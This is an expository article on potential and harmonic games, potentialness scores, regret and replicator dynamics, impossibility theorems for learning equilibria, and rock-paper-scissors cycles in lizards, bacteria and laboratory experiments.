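We can test whether an exact potential exists without solving for φ. Monderer and Shapley, who introduced potential games in 1996, proved that it is enough to check cycles of four profiles. In each cycle, two players take turns switching strategies and then take turns switching back, while everyone else keeps the same strategy. The game has an exact potential if and only if the switching players' gains sum to zero around every such cycle. This test is the discrete counterpart of comparing cross derivatives.

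With two players, let D be the first player's payoff minus the second's. If the first player switches between a and b and the second between x and y, the gains around the cycle sum to

D(a, x) − D(a, y) + D(b, y) − D(b, x).

Any payoff that both players receive equally cancels out of D. For a table with m rows and n columns, it is enough to check the (m − 1)(n − 1) squares formed by adjacent rows and columns (81 for a 10 × 10 game), because the sums for larger squares are sums of these.

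In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Suppose the payoffs are (2, 1) if both go to the first event, (1, 2) if both go to the second, and (0, 0) if they go separately. The values of D around the square are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and their alternating sum is 1 − 0 − 1 − 0 = 0, so the game is an exact potential game even though the players disagree about which equilibrium is better.

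### Matching pennies with a bonus

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, turn the decomposition into a score:

potentialness = ‖potential part‖ / (‖potential part‖ + ‖harmonic part‖),

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared labels. The score is 1 for a potential game and 0 for a harmonic one.

The harmonic part of a 2 × 2 game is easy to compute by hand. The game's graph is a single square, so the harmonic part has the same value on every edge, equal to the average of the four gains around the cycle.

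Take matching pennies and pay both players a bonus c at HH. The second player's gain from leaving HH falls to 2 − c, and the first player's gain from moving to HH rises to 2 + c. The other two gains are still 2. The average is also still 2, so the harmonic part hasn't changed, and its norm is √(4 × 2²) = 4. The potential part is −c on one edge, c on another and zero on the rest, with norm c√2. The score is therefore

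c√2 / (c√2 + 4).

Once c exceeds 2, the second player no longer wants to leave HH, so HH becomes a strict pure equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone does worse. At c = 2 the score is 0.41.

That value isn't a general threshold. If the players also receive the bonus at TT, the score is c/(c + 2). Pure equilibria still appear when c passes 2, but the score at that point is 0.5. With c = 1.9, this game scores 0.49 and has no pure equilibrium, while the game with a single bonus of 2.1 scores 0.43 and has one.

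For 2 × 2 games we can find the exact limits. Let h be the harmonic label on each edge. A game has no pure equilibrium as long as all four gains point the same way around the square. To reduce one gain to zero, the potential part must contribute −h on that edge, and its norm is smallest if it contributes h/3 on each of the others. The score is then 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.37, and no game below this has a pure equilibrium. A game with three barely positive gains and a fourth close to 4h also has no pure equilibrium, but it scores almost 0.63. Every game above that value has one. Between 0.37 and 0.63, the score doesn't determine whether a game has a pure equilibrium.

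### Random games

Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games for each combination of numbers of players and actions, drawing every payoff uniformly between 0 and 1. They grouped the games by score and simulated players who learn by online mirror descent, in this case a step-by-step version of exponential weights. They counted a run as converged if it reached a point within 2,000 steps where no player could improve their payoff by more than about one part in a hundred million.

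The algorithm rarely converged when a game's potentialness was below 0.4 and usually converged when it was above 0.6. These rates cover only games with a strict pure equilibrium, because the algorithm can converge only to that kind of equilibrium. Games with higher potentialness were also more likely to have one. When the simulations started from random strategies instead of uniform ones, the trend was the same, but convergence rates varied widely among games with similar potentialness.

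Larger games had lower scores that varied less. Candogan and colleagues' dimension counts explain why. If N players each have m actions, the potential and harmonic parts together have N(mᴺ − mᴺ⁻¹) dimensions, and the potential part has mᴺ − 1 of them. Independent random payoffs spread their variance evenly over these dimensions, so for large m the potential part accounts for about 1/N of the squared gains. This puts the score near 1/(1 + √(N − 1)), which is 0.5 for two players, 0.37 for four and 0.25 for ten.

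Low scores are normal in large games, but the probability that a random game has a pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the game grows. A low score in a large game therefore doesn't mean that a pure equilibrium is unlikely. Comparing the score with those of random games of the same size is more informative.

Bichler and colleagues also score some standard games, and their result for Battle of the Sexes looks wrong. They give it a potentialness of 0.94 and say it is not a potential game. Its potentialness is exactly 1 with the payoffs above, and also with those Candogan and colleagues use, which are (3, 2) and (2, 3) at the two events. A score of 0.94 would require a table in which the sum around the square is not zero.

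Some other publications use squared norms. *Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides the squared norm of the potential part by the total squared norm. On this scale, the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 become about 0.31 and 0.69.

### Auctions and contests

Payoffs in economic games are far from random. Bichler and colleagues found very low potentialness in the all-pay auction, where every bidder pays their bid, win or lose. With known valuations, this auction has no pure equilibrium, and the learning algorithm failed to converge. Potentialness was much higher in first-price and second-price auctions and in the Tullock contest, where a player's chance of winning is proportional to their bid. The algorithm converged in all three. Potentialness barely depended on how finely the researchers divided the range of bids.

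Varying the weights on each game's potential and harmonic parts tested how much potentialness mattered within that game. The algorithm began to converge once potentialness passed a threshold that differed between games and coincided with the appearance of a strict pure equilibrium.

They also found that first-price and second-price auctions have the same harmonic part. With two bidders, this follows from the four-cycle formula. Changing from second-price to first-price payment adds a₂ − a₁ to D, where a₁ and a₂ are the bids, and this term cancels around every square.

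Bichler and colleagues take this to support the idea that the rule for awarding the prize determines how hard a game is to learn. The all-pay auction is a counterexample, because it awards the prize by the same rule as the first-price auction. Suppose both bidders value the prize at v. If we leave out terms that cancel, D is ±v in the all-pay auction, depending on who wins, but ±(v − the winning bid) in the first-price auction. The payment rule can therefore change the harmonic part too.

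Private information raised the auctions' potentialness, and more possible valuations raised it further. With private valuations, a strategy is a rule that assigns a bid to every possible valuation. Bichler and colleagues analyzed two bidders with four possible bids and up to four valuations, which gave each bidder up to 35 strategies, counting only those in which a higher valuation never leads to a lower bid. With two or four valuations, the all-pay auction had a pure equilibrium, which learning algorithms can find.

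### The cost of computing the score

Bichler and colleagues multiply the labels by a matrix with a row and a column for every edge. With five actions per player, this matrix has about 10⁴ entries for two players and 10⁷ for four. Preparing the matrices for four players with seven actions each took two to three minutes, but the same matrices work for every game of that size.

Lin and colleagues give a formula that uses only averages, as long as all players have the same number of actions. For two players, one subtracts from each player's payoff its average over that player's own actions, then adds the two resulting tables. The sum splits into a row effect, a column effect and an interaction, which is what remains after subtracting both effects. φ is the two effects plus half the interaction. With more players, one divides each interaction by the number of players involved. This avoids the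 large matrix, but the payoff table still grows exponentially with the number of players.

### Harmonic games and zero-sum games

People often describe the potential part of a game as common interest and the harmonic part as conflict. This suggests a simpler way to split a two-player game into a common-interest game, where both players receive the average of their original payoffs, and a zero-sum game, where one player receives half the difference between those payoffs and the other receives the negative of that amount. The two games add up to the original.

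The simpler split can produce a zero-sum part even when the players have no conflict. In an example from Candogan and colleagues, each player receives 1 for choosing their first strategy and −1 for choosing their second. Neither player's choice affects the other's payoff, and the game has an exact potential. Yet the split puts half of each player's gain from switching to the first strategy into the zero-sum game. That zero-sum game is also a potential game, and each player has a strategy that is always better, so play doesn't cycle.

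A harmonic game need not be zero-sum either. One reason is that it can have a nonstrategic part, which adds to the payoffs without changing any gains. Even without one, the payoffs can fail to cancel if the players have different numbers of strategies. Candogan and colleagues give an example, shown here with the row and column players swapped:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| a | −2, 3 | 2, −3 |
| b | 2, −3 | −2, 3 |
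| c | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

At (a, x), the column player would lose 6 by switching to y. The row player would gain 4 by switching to b or 2 by switching to c. These three payoff changes sum to zero, as they do at every other profile, so the game is harmonic. It is not zero-sum, because the payoffs at (a, x) add up to 1. A harmonic game is always zero-sum if both players have the same number of strategies and there is no nonstrategic part.

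### Units and weights

Potentialness adds up squared gains from different players, so it depends on the units of their payoffs. If we double the second player's payoffs in matching pennies, the gains around the square become 4, 2, 4 and 2. The harmonic part is 3 per edge, with norm 6, and the potential part alternates between 1 and −1, with norm 2. Potentialness rises from 0 to 0.25, although neither player has any reason to behave differently.

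We can also give different weights to different deviations. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) call a game harmonic if each player's strategies can be given positive weights so that the weighted gains from deviating sum to zero at every profile. Each deviation has the weight of the strategy the player switches to. This broader definition covers every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies.

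The definition also covers the bonus game whenever c is below 2. For c = 1, suitable weights for heads and tails are 2 and 1 for the first player, and 2 and 3 for the second. At HH, switching to tails would gain the second player 1, which is multiplied by 3, and lose the first player 3, which is multiplied by 1, so the weighted sum is zero. It is also zero at the other three profiles. In games that are harmonic in this sense, replicator players conserve an energy and keep circulating. So as c rises from 0 to 2, potentialness increases from 0 to 0.41, but these players get no closer to converging.

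Choosing weights to fit a particular game raises the same concern as choosing a metric to fit a particular motion. But there is only one weight per strategy, and the condition must hold at every profile, so many games fail it. The bonus game, for example, fails when c is greater than 2.

Some learning rules can converge even in a game with a score of 0. Legacci and colleagues proved that the replicator equation is Poincaré recurrent in harmonic games. But Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that optimistic algorithms, which use recent feedback to anticipate the next payoffs, converge to an equilibrium in these games under a mild condition.

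### When only the direction of a gain matters

Players who make any profitable move respond to the sign of a gain, not its size. Lin and colleagues study vehicles that announce priority levels at a junction, where the vehicle with the higher level goes first. Suppose there are two vehicles with two levels each, going first is worth 1, and one vehicle always wins ties. When both levels are low, the vehicle that loses ties gains 1 by raising its level, and the other then gains 1 by doing the same. If they then lower their levels in the same order, neither gains anything. The gains over these four moves sum to 2, which rules out an exact potential, and potentialness is 0.5. Yet the vehicles cannot cycle through strictly profitable moves, and Lin and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of vehicles.

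For eight vehicles at a two-lane intersection, the harmonic part makes up one fifth of the squared gains. A designer cannot remove it by changing the rewards for going first, second and so on. If all N vehicles conflict with one another, a fixed order breaks ties, and there are at least three priority levels, the harmonic share is never below 1/N.

An ordinal potential is a function that rises, by any amount, whenever the moving player gains. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (Lakheshar and Rezagholi, 2026) approximates any game by one that has an ordinal potential. In their simulations, replicator players given the approximating game's rewards settle down. The method is useful for someone who can choose the rewards, but it doesn't predict what players will do with the original ones.

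### What near-potential guarantees promise

If a game is close to a potential game, the equilibria of the potential game are approximate equilibria of the original. Candogan and colleagues measure this closeness with a distance α. When all players have h strategies, α is the norm of the harmonic part, and no player of the original game can gain more than 2α/√h by deviating from an equilibrium of the closest potential game.

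The bound can be too loose to be useful. In the bonus game, α = 4 and h = 2, so the bound on a player's gain is 5.7. But no move gains more than 2 + c, so the bound is uninformative unless c exceeds 3.7. Checking the edges directly gives a tighter bound. Each gain differs from the corresponding change in φ by the harmonic label, which is 2, so no player can gain more than 2 by leaving an equilibrium of the potential game.

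Results about learning are also approximate. Candogan and colleagues report that best-response players, who switch to whatever is best against the others' current choices, end up near the equilibria if the game is close enough to a potential game. *Near Potential Games*, by Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, extends this result to continuous strategies, under conditions on the shape of the potential function. Bichler and colleagues point out that the results for finite games assume that players update one at a time, whereas no-regret learners usually update simultaneously.

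All of these guarantees depend on the absolute size of the harmonic part, while potentialness measures its relative size. Bonuses of 2.1 and 100 give potentialness scores of 0.43 and 0.97, but the distance from the nearest potential game is 4 in both cases.

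## Predicting where learning players end up

To predict play in a game, we also need to know how the players learn. Under exponential weights, the most widely studied rule, each player keeps a running total yₐ of what each action a would have earned against the opponents' strategies so far. The player then chooses a with probability

xₐ = exp(yₐ) / Σ exp(y_b),

where the sum runs over all of that player's actions b. In continuous time this is the replicator equation, dxₐ/dt = xₐ(vₐ − v̄), with vₐ the payoff to a and v̄ the player's average payoff.

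### Regret

A player's regret about an action is the total the action would have earned minus the total the player earned. Under a no-regret rule, regret per unit of time falls to zero or below for every action, whatever the opponents do.

The replicator equation has this property because log xₐ grows at the rate vₐ − v̄, which is also the rate at which regret about a accumulates. After time T, that regret is exactly log(xₐ(T)/xₐ(0)). The probability xₐ(T) can't exceed 1, so the regret is at most log(1/xₐ(0)). For a player who starts with equal probability on each of two actions, it never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

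Exponential weights belongs to the "follow the regularized leader" family of rules. The player chooses the mixed strategy x that maximizes Σ xₐyₐ − h(x), where h is a convex penalty that discourages putting all the probability on the action with the highest total payoff yₐ. The penalty Σ xₐ log xₐ gives exponential weights. With the penalty ½Σ xₐ², a player can drop an action completely and take it up again later. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that in continuous time total regret never exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest values of h.

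### Players who share a potential

Suppose two players each earn 1 if their coins match and 0 otherwise. If they show heads with probabilities x and y, the replicator equation gives

dx/dt = x(1−x)(2y−1)

dy/dt = y(1−y)(2x−1).

The chance of a match, φ = xy + (1−x)(1−y), is a potential. It rises at the rate x(1−x)(2y−1)² + y(1−y)(2x−1)², which is never negative. Both players end up showing heads if x + y starts above 1, and tails if it starts below 1. They approach an even mix only if x + y starts at exactly 1.

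In a potential game, the potential φ rises at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs across each player's actions, summed over the players. It stops rising only when all the actions each player uses earn the same payoff. Players who start with every action in use can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, because the probability of any better action would grow exponentially. According to *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024), the whole family of regularized rules converges in potential games.

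### Why matching pennies circles

In matching pennies, the player with probability x wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The equations are

dx/dt = x(1−x)(4y−2)

dy/dt = −y(1−y)(4x−2).

The logarithm of x(1−x) changes at the rate −2(1−2x)(1−2y), and the logarithm of y(1−y) at the rate +2(1−2x)(1−2y). These cancel, so the product

x(1−x)y(1−y)

stays constant. It is 1/16 at the equilibrium and zero at the edges of the square of possible strategies. In between, each value corresponds to a closed loop around the equilibrium. If play starts at x = 0.9 and y = 0.5, both probabilities swing between 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

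Over each lap, the players' strategies average to the equilibrium, even though the players never reach it. The quantity log(x/(1−x)) changes at the rate 4y − 2 and returns to its starting value after each lap. Over a lap, 4y − 2 therefore averages zero and y averages exactly one half, as does x.

### From matching pennies to harmonic games

Mertikopoulos and colleagues extend this result to every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, where both players use all their actions. These games can have too many dimensions for play to form closed loops, but play is still Poincaré recurrent.

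The proof follows the running totals instead of the probabilities. Each player's totals change at rates that depend only on the opponents' strategies, so the diagonal of the Jacobian is zero and the flow preserves volume. This is true in every game, including the coordination game above, where the totals grow without bound while the probabilities settle. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, a constant of motion like the product above keeps the differences between the totals bounded. A small ball of starting states then moves through a bounded region without losing volume. It must eventually overlap places it has already been, because infinitely many separate copies of the same volume can't fit in the region.

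The result also holds when the players use different penalties h, and it covers networks of players in pairwise zero-sum games. If a two-player zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually stop playing the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep shifting among the rest. Play can converge only if the game has a unique equilibrium and it is pure.

In *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, Legacci and colleagues arrive at harmonic games by measuring volume in the Shahshahani metric. For two players with two actions each, this metric gives a small patch dx dy the area dx dy/√(x(1−x)y(1−y)), so patches near the edges count for more. In the coordination game, this area changes at the relative rate −(2x−1)(2y−1), so it shrinks where both players favor the same side of the coin and expands where they favor opposite sides. In matching pennies, the two players' contributions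 to this rate cancel everywhere, so the area stays constant.

Legacci and colleagues call a game incompressible if the replicator equation preserves this volume, and prove that the incompressible games are exactly the harmonic ones. This is surprising because harmonic games are defined only by the gains from switching between pure strategies, without reference to learning or a metric. They also prove that every harmonic game has a constant of motion and that play is recurrent. In 2 × 2, 2 × 3 and 2 × 2 × 2 harmonic games, play is periodic.

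This proof depends on the Shahshahani metric, so it covers only the replicator equation, and only games that are harmonic when all strategies have equal weight. *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* removes both restrictions by going back to the running totals. For the replicator equation, the constant of motion is the product of all the players' probabilities, each raised to the power of its strategy's weight. In matching pennies with a bonus of 1 when both players show heads, the weights given earlier imply that

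x²(1−x)y²(1−y)³

stays constant. The bonus only moves the center of the loops, to x = 2/3 and y = 2/5.

For the many games that are neither potential nor harmonic, the prediction is weaker. Continuous exponential weights preserves volume in the space of running totals, so a mixed equilibrium can't attract all nearby trajectories. Legacci and colleagues note that only strict pure equilibria can be both stable and attracting under these dynamics.

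### Finite steps

All these recurrence results assume continuous time. In matching pennies, the loops are convex curves in the coordinates a = log(x/(1−x)) and b = log(y/(1−y)), and continuous motion runs along them. If both players update at once, a finite step of exponential weights follows the tangent instead, so it always ends outside the curve. Each step therefore lowers x(1−x)y(1−y) and moves play closer to the edges.

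With the squared penalty, the players take ordinary gradient steps and spiral outward, as in Zhang and colleagues' calculation. Legacci and colleagues note in *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* that once play reaches the edges, it gets trapped in an endless cycle of best responses. Optimistic algorithms can reverse the outward drift.

The drift away from equilibrium can be so slow that, in practice, players circle at a nearly constant distance. To guarantee that average regret vanishes in discrete time, players have to shrink their steps. Near the equilibrium, a step of size η in exponential weights multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by about 1 + η². If step n has size 0.1/√n, the squared distance grows roughly as n^0.01, so the distance would take about 4^100 steps to double.

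Finite steps also separate nearby starting points. In the coordinates a and b, each step in matching pennies multiplies small areas by

1 + 16η²x(1−x)y(1−y).

While play stays away from the edges, areas keep growing, so some neighboring trajectories must move apart. In larger games, repeated stretching can produce chaos, which makes long-range prediction impossible. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites Bailey and Piliouras (2018) for play that diverges while its time averages still converge, and Cheung and Piliouras (2019) for play that is formally chaotic with equally good averages. It also cites a proof that the replicator equation, which runs in continuous time, can produce chaos in games with only two players.

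### Noise

Random errors in the payoffs that players observe have a similar effect to finite steps, and for the same reason. In matching pennies, −log[x(1−x)y(1−y)] is a convex function of a and b, so random disturbances raise it on average. If noise adds variance σ² per unit of time to each of a and b, it rises at the average rate

σ²[x(1−x) + y(1−y)].

Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, prove much more general results for continuous-time regularized learning. If noise affects all payoffs, however weakly, every player in every game comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, and returns infinitely often. If play converges, it converges to a pure Nash equilibrium. In one of their examples, a game about deterring a competitor from entering a market, about half of all starting points lead to a mixed state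 without noise, but none do with noise.

In harmonic games, noisy play drifts toward the edges of the strategy space on average. From the interior, the expected time to get close to an edge is finite, but the expected time to come back is infinite. Some trajectories still come back, so play need not converge to the edges. No smaller set of actions attracts play permanently, which suggests that players keep switching among nearly pure strategies.

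These predictions depend on where the noise enters the model. Cauvin and colleagues compare their model with a biological one in which random shocks affect the reproduction rates of whole populations. In the biological model, noise can make any pure strategy stable, including one that isn't an equilibrium. In a model where players imitate one another, strong enough noise makes every pure strategy stable in every game.

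### What the impossibility theorems exclude

The standard rules fail to reach equilibrium in some games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study whether other rules can always reach it. Their rules are smooth differential equations and are uncoupled, meaning that changes in a player's strategy can depend on everyone's current strategies but only on that player's own payoff function. They consider families of games in which every game has exactly one equilibrium. A rule is Nash-convergent for a family if, in every game, all trajectories reach the equilibrium and all eigenvalues of the Jacobian there have negative real parts. They prove that there are games for which no uncoupled rule is Nash-convergent for any family that includes the game and all games close to it.

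In one three-player game, each player has two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. At equilibrium, everyone mixes evenly. A small change in player 3's payoffs can move player 1's equilibrium probability of playing one action from 0.50 to 0.51 and leave the others at 0.50. In the changed game, player 1 must stay still at 0.51 when the others are at 0.50. Player 1's rule doesn't depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay still there in the original game. Near equilibrium, player 1's speed therefore doesn't respond to player 1's own probability, and the same argument applies to the other players. The diagonal of the Jacobian is zero, so the eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

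The theorem doesn't assume that players try to increase their payoffs. The obstacle to reaching equilibrium is that players don't know one another's payoffs. A rule that uses everyone's payoffs can lead players directly to the equilibrium. Uncoupled rules can also succeed in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player's own payoffs reveal the opponent's.

Randomness can help players reach a pure equilibrium, though not in every game. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that with four or more players, no rule in a class of simple, possibly random rules is certain to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. But when there are many players relative to the number of actions, one such rule does so in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have a pure equilibrium.

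Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the restriction on information. They consider rules that are continuous, deterministic and memoryless, with every Nash equilibrium as a rest point. A rule counts as Nash-convergent only if some continuous function V strictly decreases along its trajectories outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of that set. They prove that no such rule exists for a certain two-player game with three actions per player, in continuous or discrete time, even if it is designed for that game alone.

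The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. If V existed, the whole strategy space would flow into a thin tube around the loop. That is impossible, because the tube has a hole through it and the strategy space has none.

Milionis and colleagues overstate the theorem when they summarize it as showing that some starting points never lead to equilibrium. In an example of their own, every state in a disk moves straight up until it reaches the rim, where all states are at rest. Every trajectory ends on the rim, but no suitable V exists, because V would have to decrease on the way from the bottom of the rim to the top and still have the same value at both. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a rule that moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium reaches equilibrium from every start in every game.

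That straight-line rule even satisfies the stricter definition in nondegenerate games, which include almost all games and have only isolated equilibria. But using the rule requires computing an equilibrium first, which is hard in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a rule with easily computed steps converged in every game, computing equilibria would be easy too. They prove that no such rule can have an easily computed decreasing function, assuming that PPAD and CLS, two classes of computational problems, are different.

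Accepting approximate equilibria doesn't entirely remove the obstacle. Milionis and colleagues show that, for a set of games with positive measure, no rule can both rest at every approximate equilibrium and converge to them, as the paper defines convergence. Resting at all of them is a strong requirement, because a player who could still gain a little has a reason to move.

Best-reply cycles can help predict what a given rule will do in a given game, which neither theorem does. In these cycles, players keep switching to their best response until they return to where they began. Milionis and colleagues cite a study in which these cycles predicted when six learning rules would fail to converge, with support from experiments on people.

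### Low regret and a shared objective

Low regret for every player does not imply that the players are optimizing a shared objective. The same regret bound holds in the coordination game, where both players increase φ, and in matching pennies, where play keeps returning to its starting point and so no continuous function can strictly decrease along it. Regret about an action is log(xₐ(T)/xₐ(0)), so it is exactly zero after each lap of matching pennies, when the players are back at their starting strategies.

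In a two-player zero-sum game, the time averages do approach the minimum of a single function. Let u be the first player's payoff, and let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies up to time T. If we add the two players' largest regrets, the payoffs they actually earned cancel, and dividing by T leaves

max u(p, ȳ) − min u(x̄, q),

where p and q range over all strategies of the first and second player. This gap is zero only if the averages form an equilibrium. If matching pennies starts at x = 0.9 and y = 0.5, the regrets are at most log 10 and log 2, so the gap is at most 3/T, or 0.03 at T = 100. The gap measures the record of play, however, and not the players' current strategies. Whenever x returns to 0.9, an opponent who showed tails would win 0.8 per round on average.

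With more players or other payoffs, low regret guarantees only that the joint frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, where no player would gain on average by committing to one fixed action. Legacci and colleagues cite a proof that players can have negative regret forever while using only strictly dominated actions, each of which is worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do.

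For example, suppose each player in the coordination game can also throw away 0.1 in any round, and both do so every time while switching together between heads and tails. Each earns 0.9 per round, but would have averaged 0.5 by always showing heads or always showing tails. Regret is therefore −0.4 per round, even though each player could earn 0.1 more in every round by keeping the money.

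## Rock-paper-scissors in equations, animals and people

In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third. Suppose a win scores w, a loss scores −l and a tie scores 0. Under the replicator equation, a population with an uneven mix of all three strategies spirals in to an even mix if w > l, circles it forever if w = l and spirals away from it if w < l. Researchers have looked for these cycles in lizards, bacteria and students, where noise makes the three cases much harder to tell apart.

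### Damped, neutral and growing cycles

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the shares of rock, paper and scissors in a population whose members meet at random. Their payoffs are

v₁ = wx₃ − lx₂

v₂ = wx₁ − lx₃

v₃ = wx₂ − lx₁.

Let s = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁. Two different strategies meet with probability 2s, and the pair then earns w − l in total, so the average payoff is v̄ = (w − l)s. Under the replicator equation, ln xᵢ changes at the rate vᵢ − v̄. The three payoffs add up to w − l, which gives

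d/dt ln(x₁x₂x₃) = (w − l)(1 − 3s).

The factor 1 − 3s is half the sum of the squared differences between the shares, so it is zero at the center, where all shares are equal, and positive everywhere else. The product x₁x₂x₃ is largest at the center and zero at the edges. If w is greater than l, the product rises and the population spirals in toward the center. If w = l, the product stays constant and the population follows a closed loop. If w is less than l, the product falls and the population spirals out toward the edges.

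The eigenvalues at the center are

(l − w)/6 ± i√3(l + w)/6.

The difference between the payoffs sets the damping, and their sum sets the speed of rotation. With w = 2 and l = 1, one turn takes about 7.3 units of time and shrinks a small displacement to 30% of its size. Swapping the two payoffs doesn't change the time per turn, but the displacement then grows by a factor of 3.4 each turn, so the speed of a cycle doesn't show whether it will die out.

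Growing cycles slow down as they approach the edges. When almost everyone plays rock, paper spreads at rate w while scissors declines at rate l. If l is twice w, scissors becomes so rare that paper then dominates for about twice as long as rock did, and each later period of dominance is about twice as long as the last. In a finite population, the rarest strategy would soon die out.

With w = 2 and l = 1, the product x₁x₂x₃ rises along every trajectory that starts with all three strategies present. But the eigenvalues at the center are complex, so the process is not a gradient flow under any smooth metric defined there. The average payoff can fall while the product rises.

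### Cycles in noisy records

Chance disturbances keep starting new spirals in real populations, so even a damped cycle never dies out completely. A long record of cycling could therefore come from either a damped game or a neutral one. A better test is to start several populations at different distances from equilibrium. In a damped game, they end up about equally far from it on average. In a neutral game, the differences persist at first. In a game with growing cycles, even populations that start near equilibrium move away.

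To tell a cycle from noise, we need the order of events, in particular whether the population goes around more often in one direction than the other. Correlations between the strategies' shares are not enough. In a small symmetric cycle, the three shares peak a third of a turn apart, so the correlation between any two is −0.5. Choosing at random among three equally likely strategies gives the same correlation.

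### Side-blotched lizards

Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are aggressive and defend large territories, while blue males defend smaller ones. Yellow males have no territory and sneak onto those of others. Sinervo and Lively (1996) followed one population on a rocky outcrop in California from 1990 to 1995. Blue males peaked in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993–94, and blue again in 1995. Hilbe reproduces their paper in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (2025).

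The changes were larger than chance would explain (p < 0.01 in a chi-square test), but that test detects any change, not just a cycle. The record also covers only about one cycle, and three types that peak in turn would do so in the predicted order half the time by chance.

Comparisons between neighbors are better evidence because they show which color beats which without relying on the order of the peaks. In 1992, for each orange neighbor, a blue male had exclusive access to 0.11 fewer females on average, while a yellow male had exclusive access to 0.23 more. For each yellow neighbor, a blue male had shared access to 0.25 more females.

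A longer record suggests strong damping. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) fitted a replicator equation with random disturbances to counts from 1990 to 2013. They also used three nearby populations, which researchers had started in 1999 with mostly orange, mostly blue or mostly yellow variants of the color gene. The estimates confirmed that yellow does best against orange, blue against yellow, and orange against blue, but each type did worst when it was common.

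In the symmetric game, this would mean that a loss has a higher payoff than a tie, so l is negative. With w = 2 and l = −1, for example, one full turn around the equilibrium shrinks a small displacement to about 0.002% of its size. Friedman and colleagues estimate that a population in constant conditions would come within sampling error of equilibrium in at most five to eight years, even from an extreme start.

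The researchers attribute the continuing oscillations to summer heat and population density, which move the equilibrium from year to year, so the population keeps shifting toward a new one. The four populations started out of step but became roughly synchronized in less than a decade, as we would expect if they were responding to the same weather.

Genetic evidence has since undermined these models' shared assumption that each color has its own allele (gene variant). In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found only two main variants, O and B, in the DNA next to a gene involved in making pigment. All 44 orange males they tested had two copies of O, while 42 of 45 blue males and 16 of 20 yellow males had at least one copy of B. They propose that a male with B turns blue if he acquires a territory and yellow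 if he does not.

Over 14 years of surveys, the frequencies of blue and yellow males were positively correlated. Either a small symmetric three-way cycle or random variation around equal shares would have produced a negative correlation. The two-allele explanation predicts a positive correlation because blue and yellow males mostly carry the same variant.

If only the frequency of B passes from one generation to the next, the state is a single number, which cannot cycle in continuous time. It can still oscillate if each generation overshoots the equilibrium. One of the two-allele models that Corl and colleagues simulated cycles every six generations, close to the five-year cycles in the field, while their three-allele model takes 44 generations. But some versions of the two-allele model don't cycle, so we can't determine what drives the oscillations from the genetics alone.

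In *Models of density-dependent genic selection and a new rock-paper-scissors social system*, Sinervo, Heulin and colleagues (2007) report similar cycles in another species, the European lizard *Lacerta vivipara*.

### Bacteria in flasks and on plates

In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale created a rock-paper-scissors game with three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. One strain produces a toxin that kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant strain, because resistance slows growth. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin producer, which is slowed by carrying the toxin gene.

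In shaken flasks, the toxin producers eliminated the sensitive strain and the resistant strain then displaced the producers, so the strains never completed a cycle. On plates where the bacteria stayed close to their neighbors, all three strains survived the week-long experiment, about 66 generations. Each result held across three replicates.

The biologists also grew bacteria on plates but mixed them at each daily transfer. The outcome was the same as in the flasks, so mixing caused the difference, not growth in liquid.

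The total numbers of the three strains on the unmixed plates did not clearly cycle. The evidence for a cycle came from photographs, which showed resistant patches advancing on toxin producers and toxin producers advancing on sensitive bacteria. Sensitive and resistant patches looked too similar for the photographs to show sensitive bacteria advancing on resistant ones, so the biologists inferred this because the sensitive strain did not steadily decline. They stopped the experiment after a week because new resistant mutants were evolving from the sensitive strain, so it does not show what would happen over a longer period.

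The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* describes later work by Kirkup and Riley that suggests a similar dynamic in the intestines of mice, but notes that other researchers were not convinced.

### Laboratory players

Experiments with people let researchers choose the payoffs. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) had groups of eight students play for three minutes at a time. Each player earned money according to the group's average strategy, and a colored map on the screen showed which choices currently paid best.

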